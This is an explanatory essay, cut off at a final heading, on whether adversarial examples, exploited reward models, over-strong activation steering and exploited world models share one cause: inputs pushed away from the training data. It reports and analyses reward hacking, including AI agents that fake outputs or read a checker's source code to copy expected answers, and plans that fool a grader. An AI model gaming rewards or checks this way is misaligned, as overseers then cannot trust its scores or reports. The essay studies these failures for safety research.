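# Leaving the Data Manifold as a Common Thread in Alignment Failures

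## Data manifolds, distributions and support

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to reduce the difference between the network's outputs and the desired outputs on a set of examples. The trained network is usually accurate on new inputs that resemble the examples, but much less reliable on inputs that do not.

One view in AI safety research is that several failures, mostly studied separately, occur because a network is pushed onto inputs unlike its training data. The four usual candidates are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network mislabels them; bad responses that score highly under a reward model, a network that rates an AI system's answers; the incoherent text a language model produces when an experimenter interferes too strongly with its internal activity; and plans that succeed in a planner's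 model of the world but not in the world. Whether this view is right depends a good deal on what "unlike its training data" means, and people use the phrase in at least four ways.

### Most arrays of pixels are noise

A colour image 224 pixels on a side is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so one can treat it as a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The set of everything a network can accept is its input space, and the number of dimensions of that space is the ambient dimension. Almost none of the points in this space look like natural images. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. If someone picked every pixel at random and repeated this until a person recognised a natural image, they would practically never succeed. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025),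 in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, estimate how rare such images are among greyscale pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. About 10⁹⁸⁶⁰ such pictures are possible, and by their estimate about 10⁵¹⁸⁰ of them, or roughly one in 10⁴⁶⁸⁰, look like the photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection.

Natural images also vary in few directions. Brightening a photograph, moving the camera a little or turning the sitter's head gives another photograph, while changing each pixel independently adds static. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe how its members differ. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) gives the example of a circle in a plane. The plane has two dimensions, but the circle has an intrinsic dimension of one because a single number, the angle, fixes a point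 on it. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu et al., 2021) used the distances between neighbouring images to estimate an intrinsic dimension of 26 to 43 for ImageNet and 7 to 13 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

The data manifold is the low-dimensional region of the input space near which real data lie. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates it with faces, where moving along the manifold changes the expression or pose, and random points elsewhere are mostly unrecognisable. A point is off-manifold if it lies away from this region, in directions in which real data do not vary.

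"Manifold" has a precise definition in mathematics, but the same text warns that machine learning uses the word loosely. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) describes the hypothesis that data lie near a manifold as still debated, and points to evidence that images fall on several disconnected pieces of different dimension. It also shows that common estimators badly underestimate high dimensions, so it is safer to read a figure like 26 to 43 as a lower bound. Guth and colleagues found that the local dimension depends on the image and on the scale at which it is measured. The data around sparse images are low-dimensional, while the data around densely textured images have nearly full dimension even at fairly large scales. Image data therefore probably don't form a single smooth surface with a sharp boundary, but a rougher claim still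 holds, that around many real images the data extend much further in some directions than in others.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

A distribution assigns probabilities to inputs. Any source of data, such as a hospital, a website or a camera, can be treated as a distribution. For continuous quantities such as brightness, any exact value has probability zero, so statisticians use density, the probability per unit of volume around a point. A region of high density can still have little total probability if it is small enough. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with non-zero probability or, in the continuous case, the set of points whose every neighbourhood has non-zero probability.

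If data lay exactly on a manifold, they would have no ordinary density, because the manifold, like an infinitely thin sheet, has no volume. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues explain that one then has to add up probability along the manifold. Density models, which are generative models that assign a density to any input, mostly avoid this problem by spreading some density over the whole space, including noise.

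To see how the terms differ, suppose the training data are points on the upper half of a circle of radius 1, crowded near the top and sparse towards the two ends.

- A point at height 1.1, just above the top, is off-manifold, although it has plenty of data close by.
- A point near one end of the arc has low density. It is on the manifold and inside the support.
- The bottom of the circle is on the manifold but unsupported, since no training data fall there.
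- A second batch of points, most of them from near the left end, is out-of-distribution (OOD): it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Yet every point in it lies where a training point could have fallen.

Guth and colleagues found that densities also differ among real ImageNet photographs, by a factor of about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰. Images of small objects on blank backgrounds have the highest densities, and images full of fine texture have the lowest. The low-density images are just as real as the others, so a photograph can have low density and still be on the manifold.

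An ordinary photograph with tiny changes to scattered pixels is an example of an off-manifold image. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, mention this as a kind of variation that natural images are unlikely to contain. The changed photograph can look identical to the original. In practice, it is hard to tell whether an image is off the manifold. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that lenses and image compression also leave small marks on natural pictures.

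Teney and colleagues also give a good example of an unsupported input that is on the manifold. Photographs tend to show cars against cities and birds against countryside. If a training collection contains no bird in a street, a photograph of a pigeon on a pavement is a natural image but lies in a region without training data.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines data as out-of-distribution when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and test. One variety is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input does not. Data from a new hospital is a standard example. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a network that labels microscope images of tissue as tumour or normal. They used images from three hospitals with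 the same type of scanner as the reference, and compared them with images from two hospitals with different scanners. The network's training data included none of the five hospitals. On two common measures of shift, images from each of the two comparison hospitals differed from the reference about 25 times as much as batches of reference images did.

They were all real tissue of a familiar kind. The network's AUROC, which measures how well it tells two groups apart (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect), fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other, so its performance did not simply follow the shift.

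Pathology networks encode which hospital an image comes from. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) examined the internal representations of 20 such networks and used a simple nearest-neighbour comparison to identify the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 91 to 100%. They warn that a classifier can learn the stain or the scanner instead of the disease when one hospital contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones. A change of hospital then strongly affects the classifier, even though every image is on the manifold.

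Data from a different source can even have higher average density under the training distribution than the training data itself. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) shows this with two normal distributions. Both have mean 0, but the training data has standard deviation 1 and the new data has a much smaller standard deviation ε. The average log density under the training distribution is −½ ln 2π − ½ for the training data and −½ ln 2π − ε²/2 for the new data. With ε = 0.1, these are about −1.42 and −0.92. The new data scores higher because its points fall near the peak of the training density.

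Strictly, "out-of-distribution" describes a source of inputs. Kindermans and Staats note that it applies poorly to a single image, but researchers often use it that way. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, complain that the term's ambiguity lets people believe they have solved more than they have, and they separate four meanings.

### The systems in which the failures occur

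A classifier takes an input and gives a probability for each of several labels. A language model takes a text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes a response by choosing tokens one after another. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer before. These vectors are the model's activations. The vector at the last position depends on the whole text so far, as Schulte and Rügamer describe. Since the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, we can ask whether they too stay near a manifold. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs.

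To train a language model on human feedback, developers first collect judgements of its responses from people or from another AI system. They train a reward model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model's score is a proxy, meaning a learned or measured quantity that developers optimise in place of the true goal. Best-of-N is a simpler way to use the score, in which developers draw N responses from the language model and keep the highest-scoring one.

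A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of an action. A planner uses it to simulate many sequences of actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome.

Last, the KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over inputs x drawn from P, measured in nats. If Q is a fair coin and P is a coin that always lands heads, the divergence of P from Q is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The divergence is infinite if P can produce something that Q cannot, so it depends on support as well as density.

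### Average error and searched-for error

Standard training minimises the average loss over the training examples:

R(f) = (1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here f is the network, xᵢ and yᵢ are the n training inputs with their correct outputs, and L measures how wrong an output is. The formula uses only the values of f at the training inputs, so two networks that agree on those inputs have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Teney and colleagues make this point geometrically, noting that a network's sensitivity to changes that point away from the manifold does not affect its predictions on natural data, so training on natural data creates no pressure to remove that sensitivity.

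Away from the training data, a network's behavior depends on a mixture of its architecture, its training procedure and chance. The behavior is often sensible, which is why networks are useful on new photographs, but this is not guaranteed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents that the same training pipeline can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave very differently in deployment. Its examples come from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, health records and genomics.

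Held-out testing has the same limitation, because test error is an average over inputs from some distribution, and each error counts in proportion to how often its input occurs. This is the right measure if future inputs come from the same distribution, but not if something chooses them based on the network's output.

Suppose a reward model is accurate except that it greatly overrates one response in 100,000. A test on 1,000 responses will miss the flaw about 99% of the time. If a developer draws one response to each of 100,000 prompts, on average one will be overrated. With best-of-1,000, the developer draws 1,000 responses per prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, which will be an overrated response whenever the sample contains one. That happens for about 1% of prompts, so the same reward model now yields about 1,000 overrated responses instead of one.

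In best-of-N sampling, the winner is one of the N draws, so its error cannot exceed the sum of their errors, and its expected error is at most N times the average. The candidates also all come from the language model's own distribution, so a search can find errors on ordinary inputs, and an input found by search is not necessarily off-manifold. A search that can alter an input freely, for instance by repeatedly changing pixels in whatever direction raises the score, has no such bound. It can reach inputs that the test distribution never produces, where the average test error does not limit how wrong the network can be.

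## The case for one common cause

Engineers who design proteins or aircraft often have a record of past designs and their scores, but testing a new design is expensive. A tempting shortcut is to train a network f to predict the score of a design, and then search for the design with the highest prediction:

x* = argmax f(x)

Here argmax means the input at which the function is largest. Kumar and Levine (2019), in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*, warn that searching for this input generally works poorly, because the search soon finds an input whose predicted score is far too high. They give two reasons. The network may be inaccurate outside its training distribution, so the search can end up wherever the network is most wrong. And if the valid designs lie on a narrow manifold in a high-dimensional space, the search can leave the manifold and produce something that isn't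 a valid design, for which the network's output is arbitrary.

The view that the four failures have a common cause generalises this argument. It holds that a learned function f is accurate near its data but can output almost anything when the input is moved far from them. It adds that the errors are worse when an optimiser moves the input. An optimiser is any process that searches for inputs with a high output, so it finds the errors that make an input look better than it is.

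### A straight line fitted to a curve

Let v(x) be the true value of an input and e(x) the network's error. Then

f(x*) = v(x*) + e(x*)

The search maximises the prediction, which is the sum of the true value v and the error e, and cannot maximise v separately. Near the data, training has kept e small, so a high prediction mostly reflects a high true value. Far from the data, e may be large, and if it varies much more than v there, the search mostly maximises e.

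For example, suppose the true value is v(x) = 2x − x², which rises from 0 at x = 0 to its maximum of 1 at x = 1, then falls. The training data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learned function is the best-fitting straight line, f(x) = x + 1/6. This line explains about 94% of the variance in the data, and its error between 0 and 1 is never larger than 1/6. It would do equally well on held-out points from the same range.

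Since the line always rises, a search picks the largest x it can reach:

| Range of the search | Chosen x | Predicted value | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 2.17 | 0 | 2.17 |
| 0 to 4 | 4 | 4.17 | −8 | 12.17 |

The search confined to the data finds the true optimum, x = 1, even though the line is the wrong shape. The search from 0 to 4 also covers x = 1 but returns an input that is worse than any in the training data.

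Both leaving the data and searching contribute to the error at x = 4. If someone picked x at random between 0 and 4, the line would overrate it by 3.5 on average. The search picks x = 4, where the error is 12.17, the largest in the range.

Leaving the data does not always cause a failure, though. A quadratic fitted to the same points would recover v exactly, so a search over any range would find x = 1.

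With only one dimension, the point x = 4 is unsupported but cannot be off-manifold. Adding a second coordinate z that is 0 in all the training data creates an off-manifold direction, and the model becomes f(x, z) = ax + b + cz. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter to reduce the loss, but changing c has no effect on the loss when z is always 0, so c keeps its random initial value. A search that can change z will then increase the predicted value by raising z if c is positive or lowering z if c is negative. In a deep network, each parameter affects many directions at once, so chance plays a smaller part than it does here.

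### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, brought about by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it. They describe four kinds:

- Regressional effects come from noise. If the proxy is the goal plus random noise, then picking the highest proxy values also picks high noise, and the goal will on average be lower than the proxy suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.
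- Extremal effects occur when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal effects occur when an intervention changes the relationship. A model may correctly predict the wind at a site, but building many windmills there can slow the wind and invalidate the model.
- Adversarial effects come from other agents with different goals. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

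The straight line is an example of an extremal effect, of the subtype Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. In their own, almost identical illustration, someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region, and selection then moves to a region where those terms matter. For the straight line, the missing term is −x². In the other subtype, which they call a change in regime, the learned relationship may be entirely correct for the observed region, but a different one applies beyond it, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above its design limit.

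The unifying view treats the four failures as extremal effects, at least when an optimiser is involved. Regressional effects matter for judging this view because they produce disappointing results even when the input stays within the data.

Adversarial failures can still fit the unifying view. Manheim and Garrabrant note that an adversary can work by creating an extremal effect, so an attack on an image classifier can be both adversarial and extremal. But some of what people call reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in a reward instead of doing the intended task, has little to do with unfamiliar inputs. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses the same taxonomy to sort 11 categories of exploit in a collection of AI agents' attempts at tasks. It classes faked outputs and hollow implementations as extremal, but it classes exploits as adversarial when an agent reads the source code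 of the program that checks its work and copies out the expected answers. Copying the answers exploits a security hole, and would work just as well if no part of the checker were a trained network. The unifying view can therefore explain only some reward hacking.

### From adversarial images to alignment

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x and chose a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign that label to x + r while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They found such a change for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied, and the changes were usually hard to see.

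They also compared these changes with random noise. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, made a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units each mislabel every image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3% of images. Random noise also takes an image off the manifold, so leaving the manifold was not enough to make this network fail. The direction of the change mattered much more than its size, and finding a harmful direction required a search.

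Szegedy and colleagues' explanation also differed somewhat from the modern one. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the manifold that random sampling would rarely hit, and compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number although a randomly chosen real number is almost never rational. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that although one can write down a classifier that treats rational numbers differently from irrational ones, this explanation leaves open the main question of why training a network would produce such a strange rule.

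Three years later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues linked adversarial examples to reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). An AI system's reward may depend on an abstract concept that a network has to learn, such as whether a room is clean. They pointed out that such a network may be open to adversarial counterexamples, and that a learned reward over a high-dimensional space is vulnerable if it is abnormally high along even one dimension. However, they called adversarial counterexamples "just one manifestation of reward hacking", and learned concepts are one of six sources of reward hacking on their list. The list also includes rewards based on what a robot can see, which a cleaning robot could maximise by closing its eyes. They also treated distributional shift, in which a system meets inputs unlike its training data, as a separate problem from reward hacking. So they linked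 two of the four failures but did not trace both to unfamiliar inputs.

Research on offline reinforcement learning came closer to a single explanation. In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions bring the most reward, normally by trying them. In the offline version it has only a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones. Many methods learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. For a recorded step with reward r that led to situation s′, they train Q towards the target

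r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all possible actions a′, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Each target therefore contains a small search of the kind that Kumar and Levine described. The record may show only one or two of the actions possible in s′, and if Q overrates one of the others, the maximum picks it out. The inflated value then becomes part of the target for the step before, and so on back through the record.

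*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that a system able to act would try an overrated action, get a disappointing result and correct its estimate. An offline system gets no such correction, so its errors build up. The tutorial reproduces an experiment in which a simulated running robot's actual performance first improved and then fell sharply as training went on. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, so this was not ordinary overfitting. That fits the unifying view quite well, since more data from the same source need not contain the missing actions. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) still described estimating the values of unrecorded actions as the field's key challenge.

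*Offline Reinforcement Learning* makes the same argument about planning. A planner's search can end in states where the world model wrongly predicts a good outcome. The tutorial calls this model exploitation.

People usually search because they want something better than what they already have, which makes it hard to confine the search to familiar inputs. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, observe that in most practical design problems the best designs lie in the tail of the data, so a search has to move away from typical examples at least a little. They also draw the link to adversarial examples, writing that a search on a learned score produces out-of-distribution designs that "fool" the network in an analogous way. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) had already used the analogy. Its method borrows a standard technique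 for making adversarial images, changing known designs step by step to raise the predicted score, and then trains the network to give the resulting designs lower scores.

Language models trained on human feedback have a similar problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the central difficulty as estimating an objective from data and then optimising it. It compares the shift this causes to the one that occurs in decision-making from old records.

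The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" for both an offline system that picks unsupported actions because their estimated value "extrapolates badly" and a language model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. These may be different failures, since long explanations are common in ordinary text and a reward model could have learned to overrate them from its own training data.

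*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of reward model exploits. Most known exploits are meaningful text with some superficial feature associated with high scores. Others, such as empty characters or malformed tokens, are not normal language and are much more like adversarial images.

In 2022 the argument also entered the debate about how to build advanced AI agents. Suppose one part of an agent proposes plans and another part, the grader, predicts how good each plan's results would be. If the agent's only aim is a high grade, a plan that fools the grader serves that aim at least as well as a good plan does. An agent that compares five ordinary plans is unlikely to find such a plan, but an agent that searches every possible plan probably will. Critics of this design did not expect anyone to build a grader without exploitable errors, so they concluded that developers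 should avoid the design altogether.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, extends the worry to most proposals for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. These proposals generally use helper systems, such as reward models, to train or check a main system. If the helper provides the training signal, training rewards the main system for exploiting the helper's errors. The "adversary" may simply be gradient descent, with no hostile intent. FAR.AI rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and low to medium for systems that learn by imitation, because imitation only rewards matching a set of examples.

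Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) take the comparison furthest in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, calling adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". They base this on measurements suggesting that the images a network confidently puts in a class vary in far more directions than the natural images of that class. If the network classifies so many images as cats, a photograph of a dog is probably close to one of them. They suggest that getting an AI system to behave well across all possible texts and images may be even harder than solving adversarial examples, which researchers have failed to do in more than a decade. They measured only networks that process images, so extending their findings to reward models, planners and AI behaviour in general is still an analogy.

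### The four failures side by side

The unifying view describes each of the four failures in the same terms:

| Failure | Learned function | Training data | Who or what moves the input | Space in which it moves | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Classifier, from image to label | Labelled images | An attacker | Pixels | Wrong label on an image that looks unchanged |
| Exploited reward model | Reward model, from response to score | Judgements of responses | The training process, or best-of-N | Texts | The score rises while quality stalls or falls |
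| Excessive steering | Later layers of a language model, from activations to next token | Activations that arise from training texts | An operator | Activations | Incoherent text |
| Exploited world model | World model, from state and action to next state | Recorded actions and their results | A planner | States and sequences of actions | The plan works in the model but not in the world |

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports a clear case of the symptom in the second row, in process reward models, which score the individual steps of a chain of reasoning. Language models trained on these scores reached nearly perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated. A measurable part of the gain in score came from changes in style.

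The rows differ in how far the input moves and how directly. An attacker keeps the changed image very close to the original, so "far from the data" has to mean off-manifold here, rather than a large distance in pixels. A training process changes responses only indirectly, by adjusting the language model that writes them. A planner chooses only the actions, and the world model predicts each state from its earlier predictions, so an error early in a plan can lead to more unfamiliar inputs later.

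Steering differs from the other three because it usually involves no search. An operator picks a vector, for example one that makes a model's answers more formal, and decides how strongly to add it, without searching for the activations at which the later layers make their largest mistake. Only the first half of the argument therefore applies, the claim that a learned function is unreliable far from its data. This claim implies that strong steering will degrade the output, but it gives no reason to expect errors in anyone's favor.

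In imitation learning, inputs can also drift away from the data without a search. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* considers a system that copies an expert and makes a mistake with probability ε in situations like those in the expert's record. After one mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never met, where it is likely to make another. The expected number of mistakes over H steps can therefore grow in proportion to H²ε. If the system also trains on correct actions for the situations it reaches, the number grows in proportion to Hε instead.

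An operator can also search over many steering vectors and strengths and keep the setting that an automated judge scores highest. The second half of the argument then applies to the judge, because the chosen setting may be one whose outputs the judge overrates.

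## The case against one common cause

### Disappointing results from familiar inputs

A search can return results that are worse than their scores suggest without leaving the data manifold. Suppose a language model's responses to a prompt vary in quality, and a reward model's score is the quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. A developer draws 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

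Only half of that is quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general rule for normal variables, which for means of zero is

average quality at score s = s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With equal variances, quality and error each contribute half of the winner's score, or about 2.3 each. Every candidate is an ordinary response, and the reward model is equally accurate on all kinds of response. The winner's quality is lower than its score because the developer selected for favorable error as well as quality, which is a regressional effect.

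The gap between score and quality widens as the developer draws more responses, but quality keeps rising too:

| Responses drawn (N) | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality if the developer could see it and choose by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Noise of this kind can therefore explain why results are worse than their scores suggest, but not why more optimisation sometimes makes them worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a second "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality, and found that the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Normally distributed errors cannot produce that fall, so the paper concludes that either the errors have some other distribution or another Goodhart effect is involved. According to the paper, the main cause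 is probably responses outside the reward model's training distribution, which is the common-cause explanation.

Heavy-tailed errors can also undo the gains from selection. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a developer who accepts only responses that score above a threshold, and then raises the threshold. If the error is independent of quality and light-tailed enough, average quality rises without limit, provided quality itself has no upper bound. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality eventually falls back to that of unselected responses, because an enormous score then almost always comes from an enormous error and is almost no evidence of quality.

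*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that score and goal can become negatively correlated among the top scorers if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. By the paper's rule of thumb for such errors, even a proxy that correlates 0.99 with the goal may become counterproductive once someone selects fewer than the top 14% of candidates.

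A decline doesn't require extreme errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a prompt with three possible responses, which a language model gives with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Because of a spurious feature, the reward ranks the rare third response highest, then the first, then the second. The reward looks sound on ordinary samples because it ranks the two common responses correctly. Under best-of-N, average acceptability is 0.74 for a single draw, rises to 0.84 for N = 4 and falls to 0.47 for N = 100, when the sample usually contains the rare response. Selection then gives a worse result than a single draw, although every response is within the language model's support.

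It is unclear how often real errors have these shapes. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But their result for light tails also assumes that error and quality are independent, which they say is probably false in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment without this assumption.

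Reward models make systematic mistakes on ordinary text. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to add a single feature, such as jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges in about 39% of comparisons, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness.

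The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one of the two answers had list-like formatting, people picked it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models apparently learned these tendencies and exaggerated some of them. More data from the same source would probably not help, because the models learned the fault from the training data itself.

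Defenders of the common-cause view can accept that noise and bias exist everywhere but still argue that serious damage begins when optimisation changes the inputs. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small language model on a reward model's scores, with a penalty for length. The responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can show whether such a correction has removed a bias or shifted the pressure to another. A developer has to examine the newly trained model's own responses to find out.

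This shows that a change of distribution matters, but short, overconfident answers are common in ordinary text and are hardly off-manifold. The rare response in the three-response example is hardly off-manifold either. A training set of 10,000 responses would contain about 200 copies of it, so a lack of examples doesn't explain why the reward model misjudged it. The common-cause view therefore can't cover every failure of a proxy, but it can still be right about the declines that occur when a search reaches kinds of responses that were nearly absent from the reward model's training data.

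### Good predictions outside the data

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, relates the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation (predicting between known points) and extrapolation (predicting beyond them). People commonly regard interpolation as safe and extrapolation as risky, and the common-cause view seems to rest on that intuition.

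*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) rejects the idea that models mostly interpolate on high-dimensional data. It counts a prediction as interpolation if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, this is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. For points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions, a new point will probably fall outside the hull unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100.

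*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that most of a high-dimensional shape's volume lies near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, over 99% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius. A new point from the same distribution is therefore likely to lie beyond the old ones in some direction.

New points tend to fall outside the convex hull of the training data even when the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Balestriero and colleagues found this even for a single curve that winds through many dimensions. They also tested the internal representations of a network trained on ImageNet, which have 512 numbers per image. When they kept 10 of these numbers, picked at random, about 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. When they kept 30, only about 1% did. Since such networks classify new images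 well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that nearly all successful predictions are extrapolations. If so, being outside the training data cannot explain why other predictions fail.

But whether a point lies in the convex hull of the training data doesn't determine whether it is on the manifold. Suppose the manifold is a circle of radius 1 and the training data are 1,000 points spaced evenly around it. Their hull is a polygon with 1,000 sides, and any new point on the circle lies outside it, by at most 0.000005. The centre of the circle lies inside the hull, yet no point in the hull is farther from the data. Similarly, the average of a cat photograph and a car photograph lies in the hull of any collection that contains both, though it looks like a double exposure.

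The argument refutes a simple version of the common-cause view, in which a network is correct inside some boundary and unreliable outside it. In a more defensible version, errors tend to grow with distance from the data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports a result that fits this version. All test images lie outside the hull of the training images, but the extent of the extrapolation is "significant yet limited".

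Whether a network fails far from its data depends on how well its architecture and training suit the true function, as well as on the distance. Some learned functions extrapolate well, as the quadratic did in the earlier example. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves a more general result for certain functions of very many variables, which depend on some variables more strongly than on others. Under a precise condition, an approximation learned in one region stays accurate beyond it. The paper also finds a "blessing of high dimensionality". In one dimension, as the approximation becomes more detailed, its error inside the data shrinks exponentially, while stable extrapolation improves only at a power-law rate. With infinitely many variables, the error follows a power law both inside and outside the data, though possibly a slower one outside.

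*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) argues that images lie on several separate manifolds rather than a single one. For example, a handwritten 2 can change gradually into another 2 and remain a 2 at every stage, but a 2 changing into an 8 passes through shapes that are neither.

Brown and colleagues tested this with generative models that continuously transform random noise into images, so their output cannot have a clean gap between two pieces. They compared one such model for a whole dataset with a separate model for each class, using the same total computation. On pictures of clothing, the single model scored 51 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, and the separate models scored 37. Separate models for randomly chosen groups scored 61, so the gain came from splitting by class. The class-specific models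 did much worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Brown and colleagues attribute this to having too few images per class. They also found that the estimated intrinsic dimension varies between classes in most datasets.

If the data lie on several separate pieces, the common-cause view becomes more complicated but not much weaker. An image in the gap between two pieces is still off-manifold. But if one class varies in more directions than another, the same change may be normal for one image and abnormal for another, so a single threshold for a whole dataset will not work well.

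The doubts are more serious for language models, where each token enters the network as a vector called its embedding. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, counted how many tokens lie within a radius r of a given token. On a smooth surface of dimension k, this number grows in proportion to r^k for small r, so a sudden change in the rate of growth suggests that the surface is not smooth there. In each of four language models, the test rejected a manifold at 33 to 68 tokens, about 0.1% of the vocabulary. A few such points are enough to rule out a manifold, but the test assumes that the surface is not too sharply curved, so a smooth surface with tight bends could also fail. Robinson and colleagues predict that responses to prompts containing these tokens will be less stable, but leave testing this to future experiments.

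Schulte and Rügamer point out that a vocabulary is finite, so its embeddings are a finite set of isolated points, which has dimension zero. The activations produced by texts of finite length also form a set of dimension zero. If the manifold is taken literally as this set, almost any vector added to an activation moves it off the manifold, even a vector too small to have any effect. Being off the manifold in this strict sense therefore cannot distinguish harmful steering from harmless steering.

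The common-cause view could still hold if data don't lie on a true manifold, as long as they vary much more in some directions than in others. But there would then be no geometric boundary, so anyone who holds the view must specify in which directions, and how far, a point has to move to count as having left the data.

### A label applied after the failure

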